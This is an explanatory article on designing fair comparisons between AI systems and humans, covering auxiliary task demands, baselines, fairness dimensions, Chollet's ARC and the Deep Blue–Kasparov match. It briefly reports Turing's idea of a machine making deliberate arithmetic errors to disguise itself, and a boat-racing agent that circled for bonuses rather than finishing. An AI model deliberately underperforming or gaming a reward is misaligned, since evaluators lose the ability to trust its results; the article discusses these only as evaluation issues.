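# How fair comparisons between AI systems and humans are built

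## What it means to pose a task fairly to a person and a machine

A human–machine comparison sets a computer system's score on a task beside the scores of one or more people. Researchers use these comparisons to judge progress in artificial intelligence (AI), and employers use them to decide which work to automate. Fair comparisons are difficult because a task nearly always requires skills besides the one being tested, and people and machines don't find the same skills easy.

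Turing faced this difficulty at the start of the field, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. The answers are typewritten so that looks and voice cannot count. Turing did not want to mark the machine down for lacking beauty, "nor to penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane".

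Arithmetic was harder to exclude, because it is mental work and machines do it far better than people. Turing wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by doing sums slowly and inaccurately. An interrogator could also identify a machine by its "deadly accuracy", but Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample questions, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

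A machine can disguise itself by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, but finding out whether it reasons better than a person requires knowing how much of its lead comes from arithmetic. Turing could pass over this because he was asking what machines could do in principle. He compared the digital computer to a human computer, a clerk who calculates by fixed rules with unlimited paper, and added that it was "not important" whether the clerk also had a desk calculator. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) links the imitation game to Turing's earlier plea for "fair play for machines" and argues that the game's purpose was to strip the interrogator of prejudice. The plea applies to the human side as well, since a desk calculator can decide who wins a test that counts errors or minutes.

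### Target abilities, auxiliary demands and baselines

Psychologists and school examiners distinguish between a task's target ability and its auxiliary demands. The *target ability* is what the task is meant to measure, such as planning or diagnosis. An *auxiliary demand* is anything else the task requires, such as mental arithmetic, fast fingers or a grasp of the instructions. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, illustrate the difference with an arithmetic test. Larger numbers make the test harder, while turning the sums into word problems changes its auxiliary demands, even if the arithmetic stays just as hard. They add that a test with fewer auxiliary demands is not necessarily easier, but it is a purer measure of the target ability.

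Examiners make the same distinction between "target skills" and "access skills". Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, gives the example of an exam in test theory, where the target skills include calculating a standard error and the access skills include filling in circles on an answer sheet without going over the edge. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, define a fair test as one that yields as much information as possible about the target, whatever the test taker's irrelevant traits. They also admit that the target is the ambiguous part of this definition. Whether a skill counts as target or access depends on the purpose of the test, so mental arithmetic can be an access skill in a test of planning even though it is the target in a test of mental arithmetic. Anyone who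 calls a comparison unfair therefore has to say what it was supposed to measure.

*Competence* is what a system can do in principle, and *performance* is what it does under the conditions of a given test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes the distinction from linguistics. English speakers get lost in a sentence with three nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar, whereas an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the definitions to machines by leaving out knowledge. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as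 when a student passes a test by cheating or a competent student panics and fails.

Machines show the same gap. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental language model (a program that learns to predict text) that can run its internal calculation for more or fewer rounds before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and then needs larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model preferred "jars", which makes no sense, but after more rounds, with no change to its training, it preferred "glow sticks". So neither a single failure nor a single success settles whether a model has a capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about systems of this kind in general.

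The rounds of calculation were part of the model's *budget*, which is the time, money, computation or number of attempts that a comparison allows each side. The *interface* and the *harness* also matter in practice. The interface is how a test-taker receives information and gives answers or commands. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

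A *human baseline* is the human result to which a machine's result is compared, and it always comes from particular people in particular circumstances. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on a collection of visual puzzles, states that its averages describe internet workers paid at one rate, and that paying only for correct answers, tightening the time limits or using a broader sample might have changed these averages. Unlike algorithms, people also tire over a long series of trials, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes.

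A *handicapped baseline* is a result from a person or machine without the time, tools, information, practice or memory that they would normally have. This usually makes people look worse than they are. Critics of machines can make the opposite mistake. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", a bias toward judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For these reasons, *superhuman* can only mean better than a stated group of people under stated conditions.

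### The ability question and the job question

Someone who asks whether a machine beats a person may want to know which has more of an ability or which should get the job, and these questions need different comparisons. For example, a diagnostic program might retain every line of a patient's long medical file, while a doctor forgets some of it. To learn which is better at diagnosis, an examiner has to neutralise the program's memory advantage, perhaps by leaving the file open in front of the doctor. A hospital choosing between them should let that advantage count, because forgetting an allergy can harm a patient just as faulty reasoning can. It should also let the doctor use whatever is normally available, including the file, reference books and the colleague next door.

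The nearest published form of this division comes from Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, who separates task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation. In the first, the usual measure is an average over the problems in a set:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, μ is a problem from the set M, E[R(π, μ)] is the system's expected score on that problem, and p(μ) is the problem's weight. If the weights match the real mix of work, this average nearly answers the job question, with only cost and risk left to add. It does not answer the ability question, because each score R mixes the target ability with every auxiliary demand. Ability-oriented evaluation tries to infer from the scores what a system can do or learn to do. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes a similar distinction using mazes. An evaluator can report a system's test score, or estimate a maze-solving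 ability that would explain how its scores change as the mazes require more or less of that ability.

In practice, the questions of how well a system performs a task and what abilities it has are connected. Hernández-Orallo allows for a gradual scale from specific classes of task to general ones. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, want an evaluation that predicts performance on tasks and also generalises to abilities, so that different kinds of systems can be compared. An employer whose work will change next year also has reason to care about ability, because last year's average covers only the tasks done that year.

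### Three repairs, with invented numbers

Suppose a task requires a plan and ten additions, and the answer counts only if the plan and all ten sums are right. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that errors are independent. The person plans correctly 90% of the time and gets each addition right 95% of the time. They get all ten additions right about 60% of the time (0.95^10), so they score about 54% (0.9 × 0.6). The machine plans correctly only 70% of the time but never makes an arithmetic error, so it scores 70%, 16 points more than the person despite being worse at planning.

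One repair is to remove the demand from the task. If the examiner supplies the sums or marks only the plan, the person wins by 90% to 70%. But the result may not hold where the demand remains. Lovett makes this point about school tests, where a score earned with an aid, or on a test designed to need less, may not predict how the student does in an occupation without such help.

A researcher can also limit the machine, for example by making its additions go wrong as often as the person's. It then scores 0.7 × 0.95^10, about 42%, and the person leads with 54%. This restores the correct order, but the gap shrinks to 12 points because arithmetic errors now lower both scores. The result also describes a machine that nobody would use, and it depends on how well the researcher has imitated human limits. Random errors are a poor copy of human ones, since a person may notice an absurd total and add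 it up again. Firestone recommends human-like limits for machines in some experiments, but he accepts that equal conditions are sometimes "impossible or undesirable". For example, psychologists who compare how rodents, children and adults learn from rewards do not use money as the reward for all three.

The remaining repair is to give the human a calculator, which makes the person's additions as good as the machine's and returns the score to 90% to 70%. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar case, in which a student fails to solve a problem in their head but solves it at once with pen and paper. The risk is that the aid does part of the target work. Lovett's rule is that an aid may make up for a lack of access skills but never for a lack of target skills. A plain calculator meets that rule on this task, but a spreadsheet that also suggested the order of the steps would not, because it would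 do some of the planning. Even the plain calculator may not be quite neutral, since a person who no longer has to carry digits in their head has more attention left for the plan.

### Why four results say more than two

The calculator reverses the order, but a single contest with the calculator can mislead almost as badly as one without it. A two-by-two design, which tests each side with and without the aid, is safer. We can add a second invented person, who never errs in arithmetic but plans correctly only 54% of the time, and a second invented machine, which plans as well as the first person but gets each addition right 97.5% of the time.

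| Invented test-taker | Plan correct | Each addition correct | Score without calculator | Score with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90% | 95% | 54% | 90% |
| Person B | 54% | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| Machine A | 70% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Machine B | 90% | 97.5% | 70% | 90% |

Without calculators, the person scores 54% and the machine 70% in every pairing. The scores are the same whether the person plans better than the machine (Person A against Machine A), worse (Person B against either machine) or equally well (Person A against Machine B). Giving a calculator only to the person doesn't solve the problem. Person A would then beat Machine B by 90% to 70% and seem the better planner, though the two plan equally well. Detecting this mistake requires the fourth result, the machine's score with a calculator.

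There are real cases like Machine B. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over puzzles in which a solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Language models matched or beat the average person on the ordinary version but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded in 2024 that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which those models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

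School testing has used the two-by-two design since the 1980s, comparing students with and without a disability instead of a person and a machine. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) describes the rule that examiners hoped to apply, the "interaction hypothesis", under which a proper aid raises the scores of those who need it and does not change the scores of those who don't. The calculator fits this rule for Person A and Machine A because it adds 36 points to one score and none to the other.

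Results for real aids have been less clear-cut. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, a review of 38 empirical studies that Sireci, Li and Scarpati wrote for the Council, found that extra time tends to help all students, but helps those with disabilities more. An earlier analysis cited in the review put the average gain from extra time at 0.37 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.30 for the rest. If both groups gain, the aid may be doing target work, or the time limit may have been too short for everyone. The four scores alone cannot settle which explanation is right, so the choice has to rest on an argument about what the test is for.

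The design can also produce a false pattern. In one of the reviewed studies, 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without took a reading test, and the researcher recorded their scores after 20 minutes and again when they had finished. Only the students with disabilities gained significantly from the extra time, as the hypothesis predicts. A critic pointed out that anyone who had finished within the 20 minutes could not improve. A machine that already scores close to 100% also has little room to improve, so its failure to gain from a calculator does not show whether it needed one.

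The same four results also answer the job question, but using different cells. If calculators are available, an employer should compare Person A's 90% with Machine A's 70%, then consider what each costs. If the person has to work without a calculator, the employer should compare 54% with 70% and give the work to the machine, even though its plans are weaker.

Few published comparisons report all four results. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan and Togelius, 2019) argues that no completely fair comparison exists even in games, and others dispute which machine advantages should count. The best-known results come from matches against champions, and experiments that slow the machine or blur its input test how much of a win depends on speed or exact input. Laboratory studies match the conditions for both sides, ARC-AGI-3 was designed for comparing machines with humans, and several reviews examine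 how researchers collect human baselines. Examinations, tournaments and open problems compare machines with human records, while studies of professionals at work mostly address the job question.

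## Arguments over which machine advantages should count

In the calculator example, planning and addition were plainly different skills. In real contests, people often disagree about which of a machine's strengths belong to the ability under test. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an article in the *Weekly Standard* dismissed its play in the first game as mere calculation, then called its play in the second brilliant and creative. Canaan and Togelius, who recount this, list the factors that can make such a contest uneven.

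### Seven ways a contest can be uneven

Canaan and Togelius call a competition unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game give one side a substantial advantage. Chess would be unfair if richer players could buy better pieces, but weightlifting isn't unfair to weak lifters, because it tests strength. They describe seven "dimensions of fairness" for contests between people and programs.

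| Dimension | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can perceive | A program may receive an exact list of the objects in a video game, while a person sees one screen and has to scroll or click for the rest |
| Output | Available actions, and their speed and precision | A program issues in one step a command that costs a person several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement |
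| Experience | Practice at this game and similar ones | A Go program can play millions of practice games against itself |
| Knowledge | Information that others have compiled | Deep Blue could look up stored openings and endgames during play, which most tournaments forbid people to do |
| Compute | Processing power | A program tries out future moves internally, while a person may not use a spare board for this |
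| Psychological | Fear, joy, fatigue | Kasparov had to rest and could feel afraid |
| Common-sense | Knowledge from outside the game | A person guesses that coins are worth collecting and that fire is dangerous |

Most of these dimensions favour the machine, though common sense heavily favoured people when the list appeared in 2019. All are matters of degree, and some are hard to measure. Compute could be measured in watts, for example, but nobody knows how much of a chess player's energy goes into chess rather than into keeping the body running. It could also be measured by the number of positions each side examines, which gives the computer a large advantage. Money is another possible unit, and it matters most for the job question, since a machine that costs several times a worker's wage is a poor replacement however well it performs.

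Canaan and Togelius also observe that people treat these differences another way when both players are human. Sports rules cover input and output through weight divisions and bans on certain drugs, but the other five dimensions usually count as skill. Spectators praise a player who knows more, calculates further ahead or handles stress better than an opponent, yet may call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

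This double standard has a partial defence. A person who remembers more openings than a rival has usually studied and understood more chess, so the memory is evidence of other abilities. A program can store the same openings without that study or understanding, so an examiner who infers the same abilities from its memory will be wrong. This difference justifies discounting the machine's memory only for someone who wants to infer an ability from the result, not for someone who only wants to know who wins under the rules.

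### The argument that complete fairness is impossible

Canaan and Togelius conclude that no contest between a person and a machine can be completely fair, after considering how far each attempt to make one fair would have to go. If critics object that a program receives a list of objects, its makers can have it read the pixels on the screen instead. But the program can still calculate exactly whether an enemy is within range of a spell, which a person has to judge by eye. A camera would bring it closer to human vision, but human eyes have blind spots and see poorly at the edges, and the camera might not. The same reasoning applies to the machine's actions, and leads from slowing its reactions to making it press real buttons with a robot arm. Equal experience would have to include related games, equal common sense might have to include going to school, and equal psychology would require a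 machine that gets tired and scared. The machine would end up "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human", with a human past.

They also conclude that success in any single game cannot show human-level intelligence, because games and programs differ too widely along these dimensions. They still see some value in such successes, and note that after a milestone, researchers often build versions that need less human expertise, less practice or less extreme reaction speeds.

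The argument is strong against claims about intelligence in general, since a general claim gives no reason to leave any dimension out, but it is much weaker against a comparison of one stated ability. By the authors' definition, a circumstance is unfair only if it *should not* affect the game, so somebody first has to decide what should. They do this themselves for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A human assistant placed its stones on the board, and they think replacing the assistant with a camera and a robot arm would not make the match fairer. If physical output can be left out of a comparison at Go, an examiner of planning can leave out whatever does not change the planning score. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, similarly argues that we should not fault a machine for needing external electricity, or reward it for working better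 than people in low-oxygen environments.

An examiner can also accept an inequality if it is clear which side it favours. A program that wins a game full of coins and fire without knowing what coins and fire are has overcome a disadvantage, so its win is stronger evidence of the ability being tested. This reasoning works only when all the remaining differences favour the loser, which is rare. But a fair comparison does not need complete equivalence, since people compare chess players even though no two have the same history.

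For single abilities, the remaining difficulty is practical. Examiners can correct only for the auxiliary demands that someone has thought of, and some advantages can't be separated from the ability being tested. Looking many moves ahead takes computing power, but it is also a large part of planning in chess, so an examiner who slows the machine down may just be testing a worse planner. Buckner also warns that researchers can define a competence in different ways, and that a disagreement about values can then look like a disagreement about evidence.

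### The essence of the game

One alternative to requiring equality on every dimension is to protect only the features that define the game. Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) took this approach in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, which discusses RoboCup, a robotics competition whose organisers want a robot team to beat the best human soccer team by 2050. The official rules of soccer do not specify a player's size or shape. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The human in the loop* that engineers could therefore build a goalkeeper that exactly fills the goal, or an attacker that fires the ball from a cannon, but that neither would impress anyone.

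To rule this out, Stone and colleagues proposed that the robots' speed, strength and precision should not exceed human-like levels. They also proposed that teammates should differ somewhat in their capabilities and communicate only through sounds that people can hear, and that a robot coach should be on a similar footing to a human one. The aim is that if the robots win, most people will agree that they won at soccer and not at a similar game. These limits were still far from mattering in 2024, when Rossi and colleagues reported that human-sized robots needed a handler to walk behind them and catch them when they fell.

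This standard is more workable than complete fairness because it ignores differences that have nothing to do with soccer. But it relies on agreement about what is essential to a game, which is often what people dispute. Rossi and colleagues ask whether it is still soccer if one player runs twice as fast as everyone else, or if a single program controls the whole team, and they leave both questions open.

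They think that chess and Go were simpler, since the computers could choose their moves by any means and winning was enough to count as better at the game. Kasparov, however, argued that he should have been able to see Deep Blue's earlier games. IBM's team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from him, although Canaan and Togelius note that none of this preparation came up in the 1997 match. A match in which the computer can choose its moves by any means shows who wins at chess, but not how much of the win came from judging positions well and how much from searching more of them.

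### How far aids can go

Organisers could give the person equivalents of the machine's resources instead of limiting the machine. Deep Blue's human opponent, for example, could have a reference book to match its stored openings and a spare board for trying out moves to match its search. Canaan and Togelius connect this approach with the "extended mind", an idea that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. On this view, a resource contributes to a system's cognitive abilities through what it does, and it matters little whether it is inside or outside the head. A notebook can play the same part in someone's thinking as memory does.

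If that is right, it is hard to say where the aids should stop. After the book and the spare board, one could add a program that warns of blunders, and finally a complete chess engine, so that the person only relays the engine's moves. Canaan and Togelius describe the absurd result, a match between human and AI in which the same algorithm chooses the moves for both sides.

Restricting the machine can fail just as badly. Critics might forbid every technique that looks like mere calculation, but a computer does everything by following instructions. Canaan and Togelius compare this with philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. If following rules can never count as mastery, no program could show mastery of anything.

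Lovett's rule that an aid must never replace target skills stops the regress, provided the examiner has named those skills. In a test of choosing moves, an aid may not choose or rank them, which excludes the engine and the blunder alarm. The spare board is a harder case because it saves the player the work of picturing a position. That work is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to cover judgement but not visual memory. The board would also help little in games with hidden information or continuous movement, which people cannot easily simulate by hand.

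The same rule applies to machines. Millière and Rathkopf liken a language model that writes out intermediate steps to their student with pen and paper, and neither aid does the thinking. But a model that passes a whole planning problem to separate planning software is like the person relaying chess moves, so its score is weak evidence of how well the model itself can plan.

### Limits as the source of human intelligence

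So far, limited memory and slow calculation have been treated as obstacles that stop people from showing what they can do. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist and computer scientist Griffiths (2020) argues that such limits made human intelligence what it is. People have limited time, because a lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, and limited computation, because each person has a single brain of fixed capacity. Their communication is also limited, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

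Griffiths derives familiar human abilities from these limits. People learn from a few examples because anyone who needed thousands to recognise a tiger would not have survived. They break problems into parts because they lack the computing power to plan all the way to the goal, and they rely on language, teaching and culture because they can't transfer knowledge directly between brains. Machines can escape all three limits. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Griffiths calculates that a person would have had to start talking over 5,000 years ago, without a break, to produce that much speech.

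A contest to solve the Rubik's cube favours the machine if it counts moves, and the human method if it counts the memory needed to store the solution. Computers can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves, with subgoals such as completing one side first. They have to memorise a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences, and a short booklet can summarise the method.

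Griffiths describes the human problem with a formula from research on "rational metareasoning", the study of how to decide what to think about. A reasoner with limited resources should choose the computation *c* that maximises

max over *a* of E[u(x)] − cost(c)

Here *a* is an action, *x* is its outcome, u(x) is the value of that outcome, and E is the expected value under the probabilities that the computation *c* has produced. A system with almost unlimited computation does best by planning all the way to the goal, because subgoals and rules of thumb are worth using only when computation is limited. This may explain why Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien. The programs choose moves for a small expected advantage many steps later, and those moves serve no subgoal that a person would recognise.

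If Griffiths is right, removing a limit can change the problem, so it doesn't always give a purer measure of the same ability. Someone who solves a cube from the lookup table skips everything that made the human method clever. *Less is More* (2025) similarly treats the brain's limited capacity as a design principle that favours simplicity.

Griffiths says that machines without human constraints have a different flavour of intelligence, and that we should expect human traits in machines that do face those constraints, such as a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth. His theory explains why people think as they do, but it gives no reason to rank a 50-move solution above a 20-move one when the task is to use few moves.

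### Memory and speed as parts of intelligence

Others count freedom from these limits as a form of intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of intellect that would far exceed the human one. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance greatly exceeds that of any existing system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

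Two of these forms correspond closely to the limits that Griffiths describes. A speed superintelligence is free of the limit on time, and a collective one can overcome the limit on communication if its members exchange what they know directly. Slowing a machine to human pace removes the whole advantage of a speed superintelligence, and testing a single copy removes that of a collective one, so under both restrictions only the quality form would still outperform people. Such a test is suitable for asking whether a machine reasons better than a person, but it would be a serious mistake to use it to judge what the machine could achieve or how dangerous it might be.

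Another reason to count memory and speed is that human intelligence tests have long measured both. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. Four of the ten are working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed, so together they account for 40% of the score. The speed component includes doing sums quickly and accurately, so mental arithmetic, which was an auxiliary demand in the calculator example, is one of the abilities being tested here.

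These components lowered GPT-5's score, though one might expect them to favor machines. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, a total of 57%, with 11 of the 40 points for memory and speed and 46 of the 60 points for everything else. It earned nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The model did not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next, so the idea that machines never forget did not apply to it as it does to files on a disk.

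Speed also counts only up to a point in this scheme. No component can contribute more than 10%, so a system can't make up for weak reasoning by answering a thousand times faster than a person. In Bostrom's classification, by contrast, enough speed alone can make a system superintelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", yet their speed component includes reaction time and the speed and accuracy of moving a mouse pointer. Critics would call those two skills an unfair output advantage in a video game.

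A more basic objection is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call on researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests made for AI. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both papers, so the two positions may be closer than they sound. A list of human abilities can sensibly guide what to measure even if the human tests for those abilities need replacing.

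### Chollet's demand to control priors and experience

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, approached the problem from the side of learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill in two ways. They can build knowledge into a system in advance (its *priors*) or give it more practice (its *experience*). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Leaving out the weights in his formula, each task contributes roughly

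generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to an average over many tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system already knows.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, but it had at least 2,000 times as much practice. According to Buckner, AlphaGo learned from over 160,000 recorded human games and then played more than 100 million against versions of itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo ranks first on skill, but Lee might well rank first on learning efficiency.

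A fair comparison of intelligence would therefore have to give both sides the same priors and experience, or at least account for the difference. Chollet proposed using new puzzles that require only knowledge all people share, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry. He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, on this plan. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, quotes his claim that ARC "enables fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems and humans". She also notes a dispute about whether these shared concepts are innate or learned in childhood. If children learn them, they count as experience rather than priors.

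A person's experience is hard to quantify for Chollet's formula. Buckner argues that critics of data-hungry machines greatly undercount human experience. People can learn to draw an unfamiliar letter from a single example, but only after years of practice with other handwriting. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the infant's brain may replay the experience during sleep. Buckner would therefore count this as tens of thousands of training examples instead of one.

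That estimate depends heavily on the counting method. Buckner puts the frame rate of human vision at about ten to twelve images per second, which gives at most 7,200 images in ten minutes, so replay has to supply the rest. Many of those images are also nearly identical. And a method that counts every glance by the infant should also count every position AlphaGo saw, which would multiply its 100 million games by the number of moves in each. Buckner has shown that the usual count for humans is too low, but not that the gap disappears. Test designers can avoid part of the problem by choosing tasks that are new to both humans and AI systems.

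### Bias in the judge

The people who decide which advantages count are human, and this can distort their judgement. Buckner, who introduced the word *anthropofabulation* for this bias in 2013, writes that judges who have it overestimate human performance and also define mental abilities by their human form. In some of the ape studies he cites, children sat on a caregiver's lap and interacted with other humans, while chimpanzees faced human strangers from behind Plexiglas. Researchers who assumed that human ability did not depend on such support overlooked the difference and concluded that the chimpanzees lacked the ability being tested.

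Buckner finds the same bias in common criticisms of neural networks. One criticism is that they exploit a scoring system instead of solving the problem. A program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Human players also exploit scoring systems, but nobody concludes that they misunderstood the game. Some players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few experience points.

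Critics also argue that networks cannot explain their decisions. In experiments on "choice blindness", people chose an option, the experimenters secretly swapped it for another, and most people readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

These comparisons show that a fault in machines doesn't prove a fundamental difference from people if people have it too. They don't show that both have it to the same degree, because Buckner gives telling examples but no rates. He also accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. A hospital, for example, could reasonably insist that a diagnostic program explain itself better than its doctors can.

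Millière and Rathkopf describe two further biases in how judges read a machine's results. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is the habit of taking a failure as proof of incompetence without considering other causes. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. The cause can also lie inside the model. A small network may learn a general method for a type of addition while answers it memorised earlier still interfere with its output.

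*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a machine lacks real competence whenever it succeeds by a different method from ours. Millière and Rathkopf reply that competence depends on whether the method is general, so a model that uses an unfamiliar method can add if the method works for all numbers.

One reply to these charges is that language models should be measured against humans, the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point, but not as a condition that every mind has to meet. Another reply is that a competence is fragile if other processes can suppress it. They answer that researchers can isolate the mechanism behind the competence and see it work.

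A third worry is that people could excuse any failure by appealing to auxiliary factors. The definition of an auxiliary factor limits this, because the factor must lower the score and be conceptually separate from the target. Anyone who offers the excuse can test it by removing the factor and measuring again.

Critics can also misuse the accusation of bias. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* contains an exchange about whether general intelligence requires a body. One side called this requirement anthropocentric and pointed out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. The other side called the accusation unfair. If the requirement rests on a theory of how minds develop, critics need evidence against that theory to answer it.

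Mitchell worries more about the opposite mistake of seeing human abilities in machines that don't have them. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She wants to borrow methods from research on babies and animals, and she set out six principles for doing so in *AI Magazine* the same year.

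Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums. An official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading tiny changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop tapping.

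Mitchell lists several ways a model can resemble Clever Hans. Its training data may have included the test questions, or it may rely on patterns that happen to go with the right answers. The objection about leaked questions still applies to exams and published benchmarks, but it has less force against the recent mathematical breakthroughs she discusses with Quanta Magazine, because leaked answers cannot explain success on a problem nobody had solved before.

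She also wants researchers to look at how a model reaches its answers. Mitchell's group found that when models solved puzzles from a simpler version of ARC, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules fitted the examples but missed the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind.

Millière and Rathkopf might suspect mechanistic chauvinism here, because an unintended rule can still be a good one. New puzzles on which the intended rule and the model's rule give different answers would show how far the model's rule generalizes. The examiner would still have to say whether the goal was to find any rule that fits or the one a person would choose.

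## Game matches between programs and champions

The famous matches between programs and champions are like case reports in medicine, which describe what happened to one patient without an untreated patient for comparison. Each match lasted only a few games, under rules the two sides had negotiated, and nobody replayed one with a single rule changed to see whether the result would differ. The matches prove what a program could do on one occasion. The complaints that followed are also useful, because the losers and critics identified the rules they thought had decided the result.

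### Deep Blue against Kasparov (1997)

IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to Kasparov in 1996. A faster version, which examined about 200 million positions per second, beat him 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and three were drawn. This is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, since each of two equally strong players has a 50% chance of winning at least two of three decisive games. Kasparov had also resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw, and drawing that game would have tied the match.

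Soon after the match, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) concluded in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the computer had not yet proved better than the best human player. They thought Kasparov played the better chess but failed to take his opportunities. They also wanted to see Deep Blue play other grandmasters, such as Anatoly Karpov, whose style might have given it trouble.

Kasparov complained mainly that he had seen no games by the new Deep Blue, whereas IBM's team could study decades of his games when it prepared the machine's *opening book*, its store of moves for the start of a game. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he demanded ten more games and, before they began, the logs of ten games between Deep Blue and a neutral opponent. He also objected that IBM was player, organiser and sponsor at once, and that it had not given him complete printouts of the machine's calculations.

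Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, responded in a talk to the complaint that Kasparov had not been given the machine's practice games. Price (1998), who heard the talk, reports in *Deep Blue* that the team rejected any request that would have made Kasparov a "laughingstock" if he had made it to a human opponent. No contender for the world title hands over games played in preparation. Price objected that the team had based its openings on Kasparov's games, and Hsu replied that Kasparov could have studied the games of Deep Thought, an older machine.

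Hsu's analogy is weak because a human contender has a public record of recent tournament games, and the 1997 version of Deep Blue had none. Deep Blue's team may have had few games to hand over, though. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin did most of the training against a smaller version of the machine, and few of these sessions were complete games because he usually took back moves until he found a weakness.

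Kasparov needed information about the program because he had prepared for a different kind of opponent. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he expected something like a commercial program and tried to exploit computers' usual weaknesses by choosing openings he rarely played. The plan worked only in the first game. The rules, reproduced in Yergin's *A Blast from the past* (2005), also allowed IBM to replace any hardware or software during play when it was not Kasparov's turn, so he could not be sure of facing the same program throughout.

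In the last game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov made a well-known mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* gives another explanation: he knowingly allowed a strong sacrifice because he assumed Deep Blue's opening book did not cover the position. If that is right, seeing the book beforehand would have warned him.

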